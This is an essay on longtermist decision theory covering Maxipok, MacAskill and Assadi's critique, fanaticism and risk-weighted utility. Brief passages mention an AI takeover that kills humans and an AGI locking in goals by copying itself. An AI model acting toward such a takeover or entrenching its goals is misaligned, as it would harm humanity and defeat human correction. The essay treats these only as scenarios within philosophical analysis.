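They illustrate the danger of this with a case called Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without the government is worth 1 provided humanity survives, then $P_b=0.99$, $P_x=1$, $K_b=1$ and $K_x=0.95$,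 so

$$\Delta EV=(1-0.99)\times 1+1\times(0.95-1)=0.01-0.05=-0.04$$

The government makes the future worse in expectation, but anyone who strictly follows Maxipok has to support it, because it makes an okay outcome more likely.

The break-even point is where the two parts cancel. If the government costs a fraction $d$ of the future's value, it is worth having only if $P_x(1-d)$ is greater than $P_b$, which means that $d$ must be less than $1-P_b/P_x$. In this case the limit is 1%. It would be higher if the government removed more risk:

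| Risk without the government | Risk with it | Break-even loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |

Adding other, independent risks doesn't change the limit, because they lower $P_x$ and $P_b$ in the same proportion. How long the risk lasts does matter. If the same 1% risk would return every century without the government, the total risk would pass 5% in the sixth century, since $1-0.99^6$ is about 5.9%. If nearly all the value of the future comes after that, a government that removed the risk throughout would do more good than harm. The example therefore depends on the danger being temporary and the harm from the government being permanent. This is quite possible, for example if people later invent good defences against bioweapons but cannot dismantle the government.

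The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If extinction has a value of 0 and a permanent totalitarian regime has a negative value, an action can do good by making the regime milder, even if the result is still a catastrophe. Maxipok, like any rule that ignores how far an outcome falls below the threshold, assigns no value to this improvement.

### The premise that would rescue the rule

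Bostrom replied to Beckstead in a 2013 email, which Beckstead published with the essay. He wrote that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, but that once it requires only maximizing expected good, it gives no guidance. He also pointed out that many trajectory changes, such as becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state, are already existential catastrophes. In his view, the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If futures vary continuously, people have to resort to "a more complicated calculation". He allowed that global values and coordination might vary this way.

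MacAskill and Assadi call the premise Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures form two clusters, one nearly worthless and one extremely good, and that no action can produce a future outside them. Under Dichotomy, $K_x$ and $K_b$ are almost equal, so trajectory impact nearly vanishes, and the 5% loss in Strong World Government could not happen.

The cluster of good futures has to be very narrow for Maxipok to give the right answer. Strong World Government can lower expected value even when the surviving futures are all worth between 95% and 100% of the best, a small range compared with the gap between them and extinction. Maxipok gets this case right only if the government reduces the value of the future by less than 1%. The less an action reduces the risk, the more alike in value the surviving futures have to be.

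#### Surviving civilizations might converge

In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity. An object that comes close enough gets pulled in, and a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might likewise go on to achieve 90%.

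They doubt this would be true of a world under one immortal dictator. The dictator may never discover what is good, or may discover it and not care. If moral knowledge changes people's motives, the dictator could avoid moral arguments to protect their existing goals. A world without a dictator could go wrong in the same ways. Cultural evolution might push societies towards a single form, but future people would probably understand the process and could coordinate to resist it.

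An economic argument also supports convergence. Suppose people get utility $f(x)+g(y)$ from spending $x$ on themselves and $y$ on moral goods. If $f(x)=100\ln x$ and $g(y)=y$, another unit spent on oneself adds $100/x$, while one spent on moral goods always adds 1. People therefore spend their first 100 units on themselves and the rest on moral goods. Someone with 200 units spends half on moral goods, and someone with a million spends 99.99%. In a very rich future, people with even a weak desire to do good might therefore spend nearly all resources on moral goods.

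MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires may never level off either, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. And a person who gives away 99.99% of their wealth may give it to build ever more temples to their god. The argument implies that most resources will go to whichever desires keep growing with wealth, and these may not be desires for what is actually good.

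#### Value might have a ceiling

If the limit on how good a future can be is low enough, most surviving civilizations may end up close to it. On one such view, the value of a future is $f(W)$, where $W$ is total wellbeing and $f$ always increases but levels off towards a limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion very happy people are alive at any time, free to do almost anything that harms no one, and animals hardly suffer. Few people would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of a future better than this utopia, however good that future was.

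If we measure total wellbeing $W$ in units of this utopia, and the value of a future is $f(W)=\tanh(2W)$, which levels off at 1, then the utopia is worth 0.96. A future with ten times as much wellbeing is worth 1 to many decimal places, even after losing 5% of its wellbeing. On this view, Maxipok is correct about Strong World Government, because the government reduces wellbeing without noticeably reducing value.

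The ceiling must fall within a narrow range to do this. If it is too high, many surviving civilizations will fall well short of it. If it is too low, the present world is already near it, and a long future would add little. A ceiling also makes today's priorities depend on how much value exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilizations. If aliens account for most of the total, humanity can change it only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough change. A 5% loss of human wellbeing would then be about 5% as bad as human extinction.

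MacAskill and Assadi's most serious objection concerns bad futures. They imagine a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Suppose people can use a technology that will either end civilization painlessly or make this future ten times larger. It seems plausible that they should use it only if the chance of the larger future is less than about one in ten, which suggests that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad.

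If goodness has a ceiling and badness has no floor, the worst possible futures are far worse than the best are good. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that about $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach. If one good solar system comes close to the ceiling, a chance greater than one in $10^{22}$ that someone fills them all with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

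#### The best uses of resources might dwarf the rest

Dichotomy could also be true if nearly every use of a civilization's resources is worth very little compared with the best use. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium", meaning whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. A civilization that didn't produce valorium would achieve almost nothing by comparison. In their precise version of this claim, good but not near-best uses are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as near-best ones.

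They reject one quick argument for this, which is that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost all possible arrangements also aren't cars, but General Motors still makes cars because it doesn't arrange matter at random. The relevant comparison is between the value of the best uses of matter and the value of the uses future people are likely to choose.

The evidence from human experience is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. Most people seem to prefer ten years as good as their best moments to three days of the best possible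 experience followed by years of neutral experience. If so, they don't believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they know, though they may be unable to imagine it. Humans did not evolve to be happy, so other minds might be capable of much more happiness.

MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this claim. They think it would not establish Dichotomy even if true, because different groups may use their resources differently.

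### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Suppose groups with different values settle different regions of space, and only some of them produce valorium. The future could then be worth anything from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much territory the valorium-producing groups control. Its value could also fall anywhere in that range if every group divides its resources between good and poor uses.

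This can make trajectory changes more valuable than safety. Suppose the probability of avoiding catastrophe is 90% and the valorium producers control 30% of all resources, so that $K$ is 0.30 of the maximum. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point adds $0.01\times 0.30=0.003$. Raising the producers' share by one percentage point adds $0.90\times 0.01=0.009$, three times as much. Nobody has a reliable estimate of which is easier to achieve.

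The number of groups also matters. If space is split among a vast number of them, good and bad regions may average out to nearly the same total value in every surviving future. That total would be hard to change, so preventing extinction before settlement might again matter most. Groups that care about different things could also trade resources until each gets most of what it wants, which would make middling futures less likely. MacAskill and Assadi's objection is strongest if a few large groups divide space and have little to trade.

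Their other general objection is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose someone gives equal credence to Dichotomy, on which every surviving future is worth 100, and to a second view. On the second view, surviving futures are worth 50 on average, and a strong world government would reduce this by 5% to 47.5. Without the government, expected value is $0.99\times(0.5\times 100+0.5\times 50)=74.25$. With the government, it is $0.5\times 100+0.5\times 47.5=73.75$. So even 50% credence in Dichotomy is not enough to justify the government.

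The result changes if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. If surviving futures are worth 1,000 on that view instead of 100, expected value is 519.75 without the government and 523.75 with it. A defender of Maxipok could therefore argue that people should act as if Dichotomy were true even if they doubt it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories. The argument also favors ever more extreme theories. Someone who gives extra weight to a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better than the rest should give still more to views on which they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better, unless the probability of those views falls fast enough as the ratio rises. If it doesn't, the most extreme theories would determine every decision.

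### Whether other effects fade with time

Maxipok could be right even if Dichotomy is false, provided that people cannot make any lasting difference except by preventing catastrophe. Wars, dictatorships and moral movements might matter greatly for centuries but have no effect after a million years. In that case, $K_x$ would again be close to $K_b$, because effects on trajectory would fade.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument supports the narrower rule of maximizing the probability that civilization survives. If even global dictatorships fade, they are not existential catastrophes, which must be permanent. The narrower rule would also give no reason to prevent a takeover by AI systems that killed all humans but continued a civilization of their own, because that civilization would still have originated with humanity. That would be a large change for people who consider AI the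 greatest existential risk.

They also doubt that the effects of everything else fade over time. They call it "lock-in" when a civilization enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and they consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, could cause it. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI system can make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. A government that had such a system enforce a constitution might keep that constitution in force indefinitely.

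Space settlement could also lock in an early division of resources. Stars are so far apart that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. The group could surround itself with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defence is that easy, whoever arrives first might keep the territory forever, along with the values they brought.

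Events long before AGI could then have permanent effects too. A dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI during those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi also mention the legal status of digital minds, the design of a first global government and the rules for claiming resources in space.

No institution has lasted nearly this long, so the argument rests on the proposed mechanisms. An AI system with fixed goals would keep learning about the world, which might change its methods or even how it understood the terms of its constitution. But those who believe that effects wash out must make the strong claim that every such mechanism will fail. Even a 10% chance that a 5% loss becomes permanent is an expected loss of 0.5%, half the benefit of removing a 1% risk of extinction.

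### Judging a rule of thumb

One wrong answer does not refute a rule of thumb. Its defenders can say that the test is how often it guides people well, compared with other rules they might realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi test the stricter principle that, in a decision with very high stakes, any action that comes close to the greatest possible overall gain also comes close to the greatest possible existential impact. Strong World Government is a counterexample, because rejecting the government is best overall and has no existential impact, but Bostrom never claimed that there were no such cases.

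The looser rule can also rest on a weaker premise. Perhaps most of the things that people could lock in, and that would predictably move humanity away from the best futures, would destroy more than 90% of the value. A follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent these, because they would count as existential catastrophes. The rule would miss some losses of only 5%, but it could still be a good guide most of the time.

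MacAskill and Assadi's alternative is to work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest delaying irreversible decisions, for example with treaties that expire unless governments renew them or a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. They also want several countries and companies to share power over AGI, and more moral debate before anything becomes permanent. Their approach considers more than Maxipok does and covers the losses that Maxipok misses. But they have not shown that people who tried to follow it would do better in practice. Someone has to judge whether a space treaty changes the value of the future by 0.1% or 0.001%, or makes it worse.

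Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Rival governments can all see a reason to avoid existential catastrophe, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of their paper, objected that people don't know how to reduce existential risk. Some think slowing AI development is safest, while others want to continue so that careless developers don't get there first. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as much to MacAskill and Assadi's alternative, which requires people to estimate effects on $K$ as well as $P$.

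The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed keeping Maxipok and adding a second target, "good reflective governance". He thinks reaching a great future requires too many correct decisions to happen by luck, so there has to be some process that makes decisions well and corrects its own mistakes. A well-enough governed civilization would try to pass on governance at least as good as its own, so this state might persist much as extinction does, and people could aim for it without predicting the distant future in detail.

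This proposal still uses a threshold but sets it higher. Let $P$ be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and $q$ the probability that it achieves good reflective governance if it does. If almost all the value lies in futures with such governance, maximizing expected value is roughly the same as maximizing $P\times q$. Suppose a strong world government raises $P$ from 0.99 to 1 but lowers $q$ from 0.40 to 0.38. The product drops from 0.396 to 0.38, so the government is unacceptable under this rule, though it would be acceptable under Maxipok.

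It is hard to know what good reflective governance requires. A ruler or an AI system could be thoughtful, stable and committed to the wrong goal, and a design that left out something important might be impossible to correct. Cotton-Barratt therefore advises against committing to any particular design yet. He would rather encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, which seem likely to help under most designs.

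Others have also begun to look beyond preventing extinction. Tremlett (March 2025), in *Discussion Thread*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether, at the margin, it was better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which humanity survives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better, Not Just Prevent Extinction*, credits research from Forethought with a dramatic change of mind about what is best to do. Forethought published MacAskill and Assadi's paper and now employs the blogger. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, has the impression that people concerned with the long-term future give much more priority to non-extinction risks than they did a decade ago. Possible reasons include faster AI progress, worries about US governance and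 greater optimism that developers can make AI systems do what people intend. Hutchinson adds that the causes may be partly sociological, and is unsure how much weight to give the shift.

Much of this shift is compatible with Maxipok. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dictatorship, so someone who switches from preventing pandemics to preventing such a dictatorship may still be following Maxipok, but with different probability estimates. They depart from it only when they accept a higher risk of existential catastrophe, or pass up a chance to reduce that risk, to make an already acceptable future better.

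## Small probabilities of very large gains

Bostrom's argument for Maxipok multiplies a very small change in probability by a very large number of lives. Many people find no mistake in the multiplication but still reject the result. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one in $10^{10}$ chance of saving $10^{15}$. The gamble has an expected value of $10^{-10}\times 10^{15}=100{,}000$ lives, so someone who maximizes expected value takes it, although the donor will almost certainly save nobody. If the probability were a thousand times smaller, the gamble would still have the higher expected value as long as the prize were more than ten times larger.

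Philosophers call this implication fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the claim that for any sure gain $v$ and any probability above zero, there is some finite gain $V$ so large that having that probability of getting $V$ is better than getting $v$ for certain. In the paper's main example, someone with $2,000 can either buy bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research donation has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist. Even if that chance is 1 in $10^{100}$, expected value favors the research, and it would still do so if the number of minds were finite but large enough.

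### Arguments for and against fanaticism

The main argument for fanaticism uses a long series of small trades. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket that had a probability of less than $10^{-21}$ of giving $10^{50{,}000}$ years.

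Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must have one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, one should accept the final ticket, and recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. Under a timid theory, at some point a tiny drop in probability matters more than any increase in the prize. Under a non-transitive theory, every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is still no better than the first. The donor faces the same choice, because about 23,000 of these trades lead from a certain gain to one chance in $10^{10}$.

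Wilkinson uses a version of this argument too, but admits that it may not persuade everyone. Some may find it easier to believe that at some point, perhaps a vague one, no prize can make up for a lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas therefore describe a raffle that makes timidity look worse. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A better machine saves 10,000 lives with probability 0.099 and 999 lives with probability 0.001. The next one saves 100,000 or 998, with the same probabilities. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1003}$ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original 10% chance is at least as good as this must reject at least one of the improvements, even though each saves one fewer life in a rare case and otherwise saves ten times as many.

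The main argument against fanaticism is that its conclusion is too hard to believe. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. These results are a good reason to distrust an urge to ignore a 1% chance, but a weaker reason to distrust an urge to ignore a chance of 1 in $10^{10}$. The devil's trades also rely on intuition, and nobody has reliable intuitions about $10^{50{,}000}$ years.

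The philosopher Bradley Monton objects more specifically that the long-run argument for expected value fails here, because a person lives only once and makes too few choices for a very unlikely prize to turn up. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so even fanatical choices will eventually succeed if everyone makes them. For the donor's gamble, it would take about $10^{10}$ independent attempts to have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attempts to prevent human extinction are also far from independent, because they all concern the same few events.

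It may be possible to keep maximizing expected value but dispute the numbers used to calculate it. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that other possible gods might reward the opposite choice. This could help when the only basis for the tiny probability is a stranger's promise, but it helps less when there is real evidence that one option is slightly more likely to produce the enormous gain.

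Christian Tarsney takes a middle position called permissivism. According to a summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks people who doubt fanaticism should have incomplete preferences, which are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. On this view, neither the sure 1,000 nor the gamble has to be better than the other.

### Thresholds and the grouping of choices

If the donor wants to maximize the chance of saving at least 1,000 lives, the sure option is better because it is certain to succeed. Increasing the gamble's prize would not change this, because a step utility counts $10^{15}$ lives the same as 1,000. If the threshold were 1,001 lives, however, the donor would have to take the gamble.

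The verdict can also depend on how the donor groups choices. Suppose a foundation requires every grant to have at least an even chance of success. If 100 independent programmes apply separately, each with a 1% chance, the foundation would reject them all. But the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$, so it would approve all 100 if they applied together.

The probability-of-success rule can change which option it selects in the same way, even if the line rises in proportion to the number of programmes. Suppose an ordinary programme has a 50% chance of saving 10 lives and a speculative one has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If the line is 8 lives for a single programme, the rule selects the ordinary one, which has a 50% chance of reaching it, compared with 1% for the speculative one. For 100 programmes, the line is 800 lives. At least 80 of the 100 ordinary programmes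 must succeed to reach it, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. Only one of the 100 speculative programmes must succeed, and the chance of that is 63%, so the rule now selects the speculative programmes. They have the higher expected value in both cases, at 10 lives per programme compared with 5 for the ordinary ones.

Someone who uses a threshold therefore has to decide whether to apply it to each grant, each year's budget or a lifetime of giving, because the rule doesn't determine which. Grouping programmes helps only when they are independent. If all 100 depend on a single assumption with a 1% chance of being true, the chance of any success is at most 1%. Even 100 gambles like the donor's would have only about one chance in $10^8$ of producing any success.

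### Limits on value and on probability

If the donor's utility has an upper limit, some probabilities are too small for any prize to justify the gamble. Suppose utility rises in proportion to lives saved up to some ceiling and then stays flat. The gamble is then worth at most $10^{-10}$ times the ceiling, so the donor takes the sure 1,000 if the ceiling is below $10^{13}$ lives. That is more than a thousand times the present world population, so even a donor with a high ceiling can refuse the gamble.

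The drawback of a ceiling is timidity near it. If the ceiling is $10^{12}$ lives, a 50% chance of saving $10^{12}$ counts as better than a 49.9% chance of saving $10^{15}$. Ceilings can also make distant events matter in strange ways, as the debate over Dichotomy showed. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every timid theory has this problem. Suppose another galaxy contains many good lives with probability $p$ and none otherwise, and we can't affect it. One option creates some lives here in a tiny fraction of the cases where that galaxy is empty. Another creates a trillion times as many lives here, with a trillion times the probability, but in the cases where that galaxy is inhabited. The second option seems obviously better, but a timid theory implies otherwise in some case of this kind.

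Wilkinson makes a related argument that if fanaticism were false, whether to help people today would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and he thinks it should not. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines both arguments, and Wilkinson has since defended his own in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

Other people prefer to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton calls it "Nicolausian discounting". In the simplest version, the donor ignores any outcome whose probability is below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But the probability of an outcome depends on how specifically one describes it. Ten more years of happy life might have a 50% chance, but the years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below one in a million. Someone who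 ignored all of these ways would ignore the whole benefit.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The donor then ignores the $10^{15}$ lives because they lie in the top millionth of the gamble's outcomes. The result no longer depends on how the outcomes are described, but it still depends on whether risks are considered separately or together. A driver who ignores a one in ten million chance of death on each trip has no reason to wear a seat belt, even though the risk over 50,000 trips is about 0.5%.

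The choice of cutoff also needs a justification. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so any rule that lets them ignore events of probability zero must allow some margin of error $\varepsilon$. Wilkinson replies that the rule with this margin would itself need a margin, so people could ignore anything below $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually everything. Smith could answer that a practical cutoff need not grow each time someone applies it, but he would then need a reason to choose one value over another.

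### Risk-weighted expected utility

A person can also be cautious without using any cutoff, by giving more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble and less to the better ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this idea into risk-weighted expected utility. If the outcomes run from worst to best, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the formula is

$$REU(X)=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(X\ge x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

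The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the weighted gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one. Expected utility weights each gain by the probability $p$ of doing at least that well. Here the weight is $r(p)$, where the risk function $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as $p$ rises. If $r(p)=p$, the result is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, unlikely gains lose most of their weight.

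Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a trip to the beach with utility 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 4. With $r(p)=p^2$, its risk-weighted expected utility is

$$2+0.8^2\times(3-2)+0.4^2\times(6-3)=2+0.64+0.48=3.12$$

With this risk function, the donor's gamble is worth $(10^{-10})^2\times 10^{15}=10^{-5}$ lives, far less than 1,000. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory is still reckless unless utility has an upper limit. Squaring the probability only increases the prize needed for the theory to favor the gamble. Here any prize above $10^{23}$ lives would be enough, and Bostrom's figure of $10^{52}$ possible future lives is far larger than that.

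Grouping choices can also weaken this kind of caution. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people, an expected 1.01 cures. A cautious person may prefer the certain cure. But if the same choice arises 10,000 times, taking the gamble every time will probably cure close to 10,100 people, so the gambles no longer seem very risky. Someone who maximizes expected utility with a logarithmic utility function would now choose the gambles.

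The effect depends on how cautious the person is. With $r(p)=p^2$, the risk-weighted value of a gamble is the expected value of the worse of two independent tries. This is 0.0101 cures for one gamble and about 9,530 for 10,000 gambles, which is less than the 10,000 certain cures. The gambles have a higher risk-weighted value than the certain cures only after roughly 320,000 repetitions. Wilkinson concludes that risk-averse theories remain a real alternative to expected value, especially when stakes are very high or a person has few choices left to make.

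### The state of the world or one's own difference

A threshold can apply to how the world turns out or to how much difference the chooser makes. The donor who wants to be likely to save at least 1,000 lives is using the second kind. Maxipok uses the first kind, so tiny probabilities can still determine what it recommends. Suppose the donor could either save 1,000 lives for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by one part in $10^{10}$. If the first option doesn't affect existential risk, a strict follower of Maxipok must choose the second, no matter how many lives the first would save.

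Many donors care about the difference they personally make. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor called Evie who has $1,000 to give. She believes that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but her donation might have only one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. She is tempted to fund a health programme instead because it will probably do some good. Risk aversion can explain this choice only if it applies to her own impact. If she were averse to risk in how the world turns out, she might have even more reason to try to prevent a catastrophe.

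Greaves and colleagues argue that caution about one's own difference conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. In one of their cases, a fair coin decides how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Without intervention, the world's value will be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds 0 on heads and 25 on tails. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference of at least 5 picks A, and so does anyone who is cautious enough about their own impact. But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, whereas B gives it an even chance of 10 or 25, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B.

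The conflict is clearer when several people act. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose either a safe project that saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing 0.1 of a life, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If Rio and Renzo are cautious about the difference they each make, they will choose the safe projects and achieve a total of 3.8, although the two risky projects together would have been certain to achieve 4.

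One reply is that people may want their own lives to be meaningful as well as wanting a better world. A donor who spends years trying to prevent a disaster that would never have happened may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues accept that this could explain the preference, which they don't claim is always morally wrong. But they think the preference makes little sense for someone whose life is supposed to get its meaning from benevolence, because that person would be choosing a worse prospect for others in order to feel that they had helped them.

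Their argument removes one common reason for refusing a tiny chance of an enormous gain, which is that the donor personally will probably achieve nothing. It doesn't show that a donor should accept every such gamble, because someone can be purely benevolent and still have a utility function for the state of the world that has an upper limit. Rio and Renzo could also avoid the problem by being cautious about what they achieve together. But it is hard to see why the group should include only those two, and if it includes everyone, being cautious about what the group achieves is close to caring about the world as a whole.

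### When risk aversion favors extinction

Buchak compares three ways to help the world, all with the same expected value. A steady programme makes ordinary outcomes slightly better. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, makes a terrible outcome less likely. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a plan to settle Mars, makes a wonderful outcome more likely. Suppose the terrible outcome has utility −100 and probability 10%, the wonderful one has utility 100 and probability 10%, and the ordinary one has utility 0. The insurance and the lottery ticket each change a probability by one percentage point. With $r(p)=p^2$, the gains are:

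| Programme | Gain in expected utility | Gain in risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.81 |
| Steady programme | 1 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.21 |

Being risk-averse about how the world goes therefore strengthens the case for preventing a catastrophe, provided the catastrophe is the worst thing that could happen. Buchak finds that people who dislike unknown probabilities instead prefer the steady programme to the other two, if its effects are well known and the others' are not.

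But extinction may not be the worst outcome, because humanity could survive for a very long time in misery. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2022 that risk aversion can then favor hastening extinction. Suppose a long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a long miserable one has a probability of 1 in 10 million. The happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, and every other outcome, including early extinction, has a value of roughly zero. Expected value favors survival, because the happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one. But with $r(p)=p^2$, the happy future has a weight of $(10^{-5})^2=10^{-10}$, while the miserable future has a weight of $1-(1-10^{-7})^2$, or about $2\times 10^{-7}$. The miserable future counts about 2,000 times as much as the happy one, so a person with this attitude to risk would prefer extinction to taking the chance.

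The result depends heavily on the probability of misery. In this example, survival is the better choice if the miserable future has a probability below about $5\times 10^{-11}$, and nobody can estimate such a probability with confidence. The example also assumes that the worst lives are as bad as the best are good. Maxipok avoids the conclusion because it counts a permanently miserable future as a catastrophe along with extinction, so hastening extinction can only reduce the chance of an okay outcome.

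A second version of the argument applies even to people who are not risk-averse. Buchak argues that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume they are as cautious as is reasonable. Nobody knows how future people will feel about risk, so perhaps even a risk-neutral donor should choose cautiously on their behalf. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that there is no satisfactory way to combine the attitudes of everyone affected when our choices also determine who will exist.

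Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one 11 and the other 0. Total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 whichever way the coin landed. But if both people have the risk function $r(p)=p^2$, the flip is worth $0.5^2\times 11=2.75$ to each, so they would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes to risk seems to require calculating what the flip is worth to each person before adding the results. Mogensen argues that this method may break down when some people exist only in certain outcomes, as they do in any choice about extinction. Adding up the welfare in each outcome first avoids that problem, but it counts the coin flip as an improvement even though both people would refuse it. A donor who adds up welfare first therefore cannot defend the method as respect for other people's attitudes.

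This objection does not affect the first version, since a risk-averse donor may still personally prefer extinction. Mogensen writes that Pettigrew uses the argument to cast doubt on setting priorities by combining a theory of value with a theory of choice and accepting whatever they imply. Someone who already favors expected value can instead see the argument as a reason to reject risk-weighted expected utility.

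### A comparison of charities

In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities tested how much these attitudes would affect a donor's choice between real and hypothetical projects. Its paper *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compared the benefits of spending $1,000 on global health, animal welfare or the prevention of catastrophes. The two catastrophe projects were hypothetical. The "conservative" one was fairly likely to reduce risk. The "risky" one had a higher expected value but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Each was modeled with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and again with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

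The table shows some of the results for moderate risk aversion. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and each further point means ten times as much. A negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value | Cautious about one's own difference | Cautious about the worst states of the world | The same, with strong dislike of unknown probabilities |
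|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky catastrophe project, longer effects | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative catastrophe project, longer effects | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky catastrophe project, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative catastrophe project, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

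The longer-lasting catastrophe projects have the highest expected value, but all four catastrophe projects become worse than doing nothing for a donor who is moderately cautious about the difference their donation makes. Their scores turn negative because the projects might increase the risk of catastrophe, and a cautious donor gives that possibility extra weight. The possibility of having no effect would only bring a project's value closer to zero. This result doesn't require much caution. Someone who maximizes expected value would give up saving 10 people for certain for a 1% chance of saving 1,000. In this model, a donor who needs at least a 3% chance to make that trade would refuse to fund any of the catastrophe projects.

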